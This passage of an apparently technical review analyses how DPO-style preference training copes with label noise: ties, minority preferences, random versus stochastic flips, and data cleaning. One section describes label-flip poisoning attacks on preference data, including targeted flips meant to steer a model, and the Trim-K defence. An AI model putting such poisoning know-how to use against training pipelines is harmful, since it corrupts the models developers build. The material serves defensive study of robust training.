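Developers usually discard close pairs, which protects quality but leaves the model overconfident about them. After DPO training at β = 0.1 on clear pairs alone, the model's scaled margins on new ties had a standard deviation of 13. A margin of 13 means the model assigns a probability above 99.999% to one response being preferred. Under the Rao–Kupper loss, the standard deviation was 1.3.

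These results seem to conflict with those for β-DPO and MADPO, where close pairs were the most useful. The reason may be that the translation pairs were closer. They had the smallest difference the researchers could find, whereas people still preferred one response in many of the close pairs in HH and TL;DR.

### Minority preferences

A tie label does not help when annotators hold strong and opposite views. This happened on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Suppose that 70% of annotators sincerely prefer answer A, 30% sincerely prefer B, and nobody makes an error. With unlimited labels for the pair, the losses would lead to these results at β = 0.1:

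| Loss | Preference for A that the model learns | Factor by which the odds of A against B grow |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 62% | 130 |
| DPO | 70% | 4,800 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 83% | 10 million |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 84% | 23 million |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 95% | 11 trillion |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | no limit |

rDPO, Dr. DPO and ROPO treat part of the minority as mistakes and strengthen the majority's preference. Smoothing works the other way and gives the minority more weight than its numbers justify.

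The last column shows that changing the loss is not enough to protect a minority. The factor is the odds of the learned preference raised to the power 1/β, a formula that Chen, Malladi and colleagues state for ordinary DPO. If the reference policy gave both answers equal probability, even DPO would almost never produce B at β = 0.1, whereas at β = 1 it would produce A and B in a 70 to 30 ratio. For a developer who wants a model's answers to reflect the spread of opinion, β may therefore matter more than the choice of robust loss.

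Ordinary reward models have a similar fault. Zhang and colleagues found that these models scored the two answers about as far apart on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. A model that predicted a distribution of rewards for each answer was better at recognising contested pairs. They also found that language models used as judges consistently pick a winner where people disagree, and mark down answers that refuse or ask for clarification. Win rates from such judges can therefore favour a loss that trains the model towards the majority's preference.

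### Deliberate tampering

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, describes a defence called Trim-K, which removes the K highest-scoring pairs before training, where K is a number the developer chooses. It scores each pair by how far flipping the label would shift the pair's gradient. This amount is fixed in a log-linear policy and does not depend on which answer the label favours. Trim-K does not try to find the labels that an attacker reversed.

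If the attacker reversed at most K of N labels, the gradient on the trimmed data differs from the gradient on the full, clean data by no more than

the change caused by dropping K clean pairs + K × δ / (N − K)

where δ is the highest score among the pairs that remain. A further theorem turns this into a limit on how far the trained policy can drift from the one that clean data would have produced. It holds for any length of training, provided that the parameters stay within a fixed distance of the reference policy's.

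The paper's explicit bound for Trim-K is never smaller than the one for plain DPO. Without trimming, K reversed labels can shift DPO's average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The explicit upper limit for the first term in the Trim-K bound, the effect of dropping pairs, already contains this sum. Trimming therefore helps only when the actual effect of dropping the pairs is well below that limit.

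The researchers tested this on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, using a log-linear policy on 384 text features instead of a language model. They reversed 30% of the labels, which they call a stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. When the attacker reversed the highest-scoring pairs, DPO ended at a KL divergence of 0.155 from the policy trained on clean data, and Trim-K ended at 0.018. Here Trim-K removes exactly the pairs the attacker altered, so the 0.018 mostly reflects the loss of 30% of the data.

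A more realistic attack aimed to steer the model towards a chosen target. When both methods included a penalty on distance from the reference parameters, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118.

A developer must also guess K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, training loses more sound data. Against smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than it prevented. A softer version keeps the high-scoring pairs at reduced weight. In the main experiment, the highest-scoring pair kept about 9% of its weight, and pairs near the cutoff kept almost all of theirs.

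Trim-K does little to protect against ordinary mistakes. Random flips are equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring pairs, so trimming leaves the flip rate unchanged. Trim-K also removes the pairs whose answers differ most and keeps the near-ties, while most developers do the opposite when they clean a dataset.

### The case for random flips

Random flips are practical for testing because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong, controls how many there are, and can calculate what each loss should learn from them. Cho et al. and Qu et al. both reverse the same pairs for every method, so differences between methods do not come from different corrupted labels.

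Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that the results carry over to other kinds of noise. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its preferences as the truth, then trained a smaller model with DPO on TL;DR and on Anthropic's Helpful data. They compared three sources of error:

- Random noise reversed every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise drew labels from a Bradley–Terry model, so close pairs had more reversals.
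- Gaussian noise added a random error to each answer's reward, to imitate an imperfect reward model.

At the same overall flip rate, the three types of noise did similar harm. Below a flip rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, while above 40% it could lower it by 20 to 30. Each result came from five to ten training runs with different random seeds, more than most studies in this literature use.

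But the type of noise did affect which remedies worked. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only pairs whose responses had clearly different scores under the true reward model. This helped with stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when it removed more than half of the data, because those errors occur mostly in pairs with similar scores. It didn't help with random noise, because random flips are just as common in pairs with clearly different scores. Tests using only random flips would therefore have missed the method's benefit.

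The right change to β also depends on the kind of noise. Stochastic noise divides every reward gap by the same number, so with unlimited labels a single lower β would restore all the margins, but no single β can do this for random flips. On TL;DR, going from 20% to 40% stochastic noise shrinks the gaps by a factor of about 4.3, and dividing β by 4.3 would compensate. Gao and colleagues instead tried raising β, which generally didn't help and sometimes made results on TL;DR worse under both random and stochastic noise.

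None of the three sources of error is consistently biased, for example towards long answers, so the finding that they do similar harm does not extend to a judging model that makes the same mistake thousands of times.

Flipping labels in a real dataset also adds new errors to those already there. If 20% of the labels were already wrong, reversing 40% at random would bring the total to 44%. The test would compare error rates of 20% and 44%, although they would be labelled 0% and 40% in its table.

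### Cleaning the data instead

Developers can also look for wrong labels before training, without changing the loss. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways to do this on four datasets. They didn't add any flips, so their results concern whatever noise the datasets already had. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

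The most successful method used a committee of six public reward models. It removed a pair when more than half of them preferred the answer labelled as worse. The table compares this with reversing the label instead, with acting only when all six models agreed, and with a method that ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts. The figures are average rewards:

| Treatment | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
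|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority against the label: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority against the label: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six against the label: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six against the label: reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs whose labels a majority of the six models disagreed with gave the highest reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Reversing those labels did worse than removing the pairs on every dataset, and on three it did worse than leaving the data unchanged. If most of these labels had been errors, reversing them should have worked at least as well as removal, since a corrected label still carries information. The result suggests that many were near-ties or differences of taste. On HH, reversing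 did beat removing when all six models disagreed with the label, perhaps because more of those labels were errors.

Label quality does not easily explain some of the differences. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs whose labels all six models contradicted cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, yet removing those pairs along with others raised it to 8.48. Training may have been unstable on that dataset. Keeping only complex prompts also gave better results than using the full data in three of four cases, though barely on HelpSteer2. A gain from removing pairs therefore does not prove that their labels were wrong.

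The scoring may also favour the committee, because a reward model evaluated data that other reward models had selected. If the reward models share a bias towards long or confident answers, cleaning would remove labels that reflect other preferences, and the score would rise. Qu and colleagues took a similar risk when they built a clean reference set by reversing labels that three language models all marked as wrong.

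Yeh and Li used DPO throughout their main comparison, so it doesn't show whether cleaning the data works better than a robust loss or improves results when combined with one.
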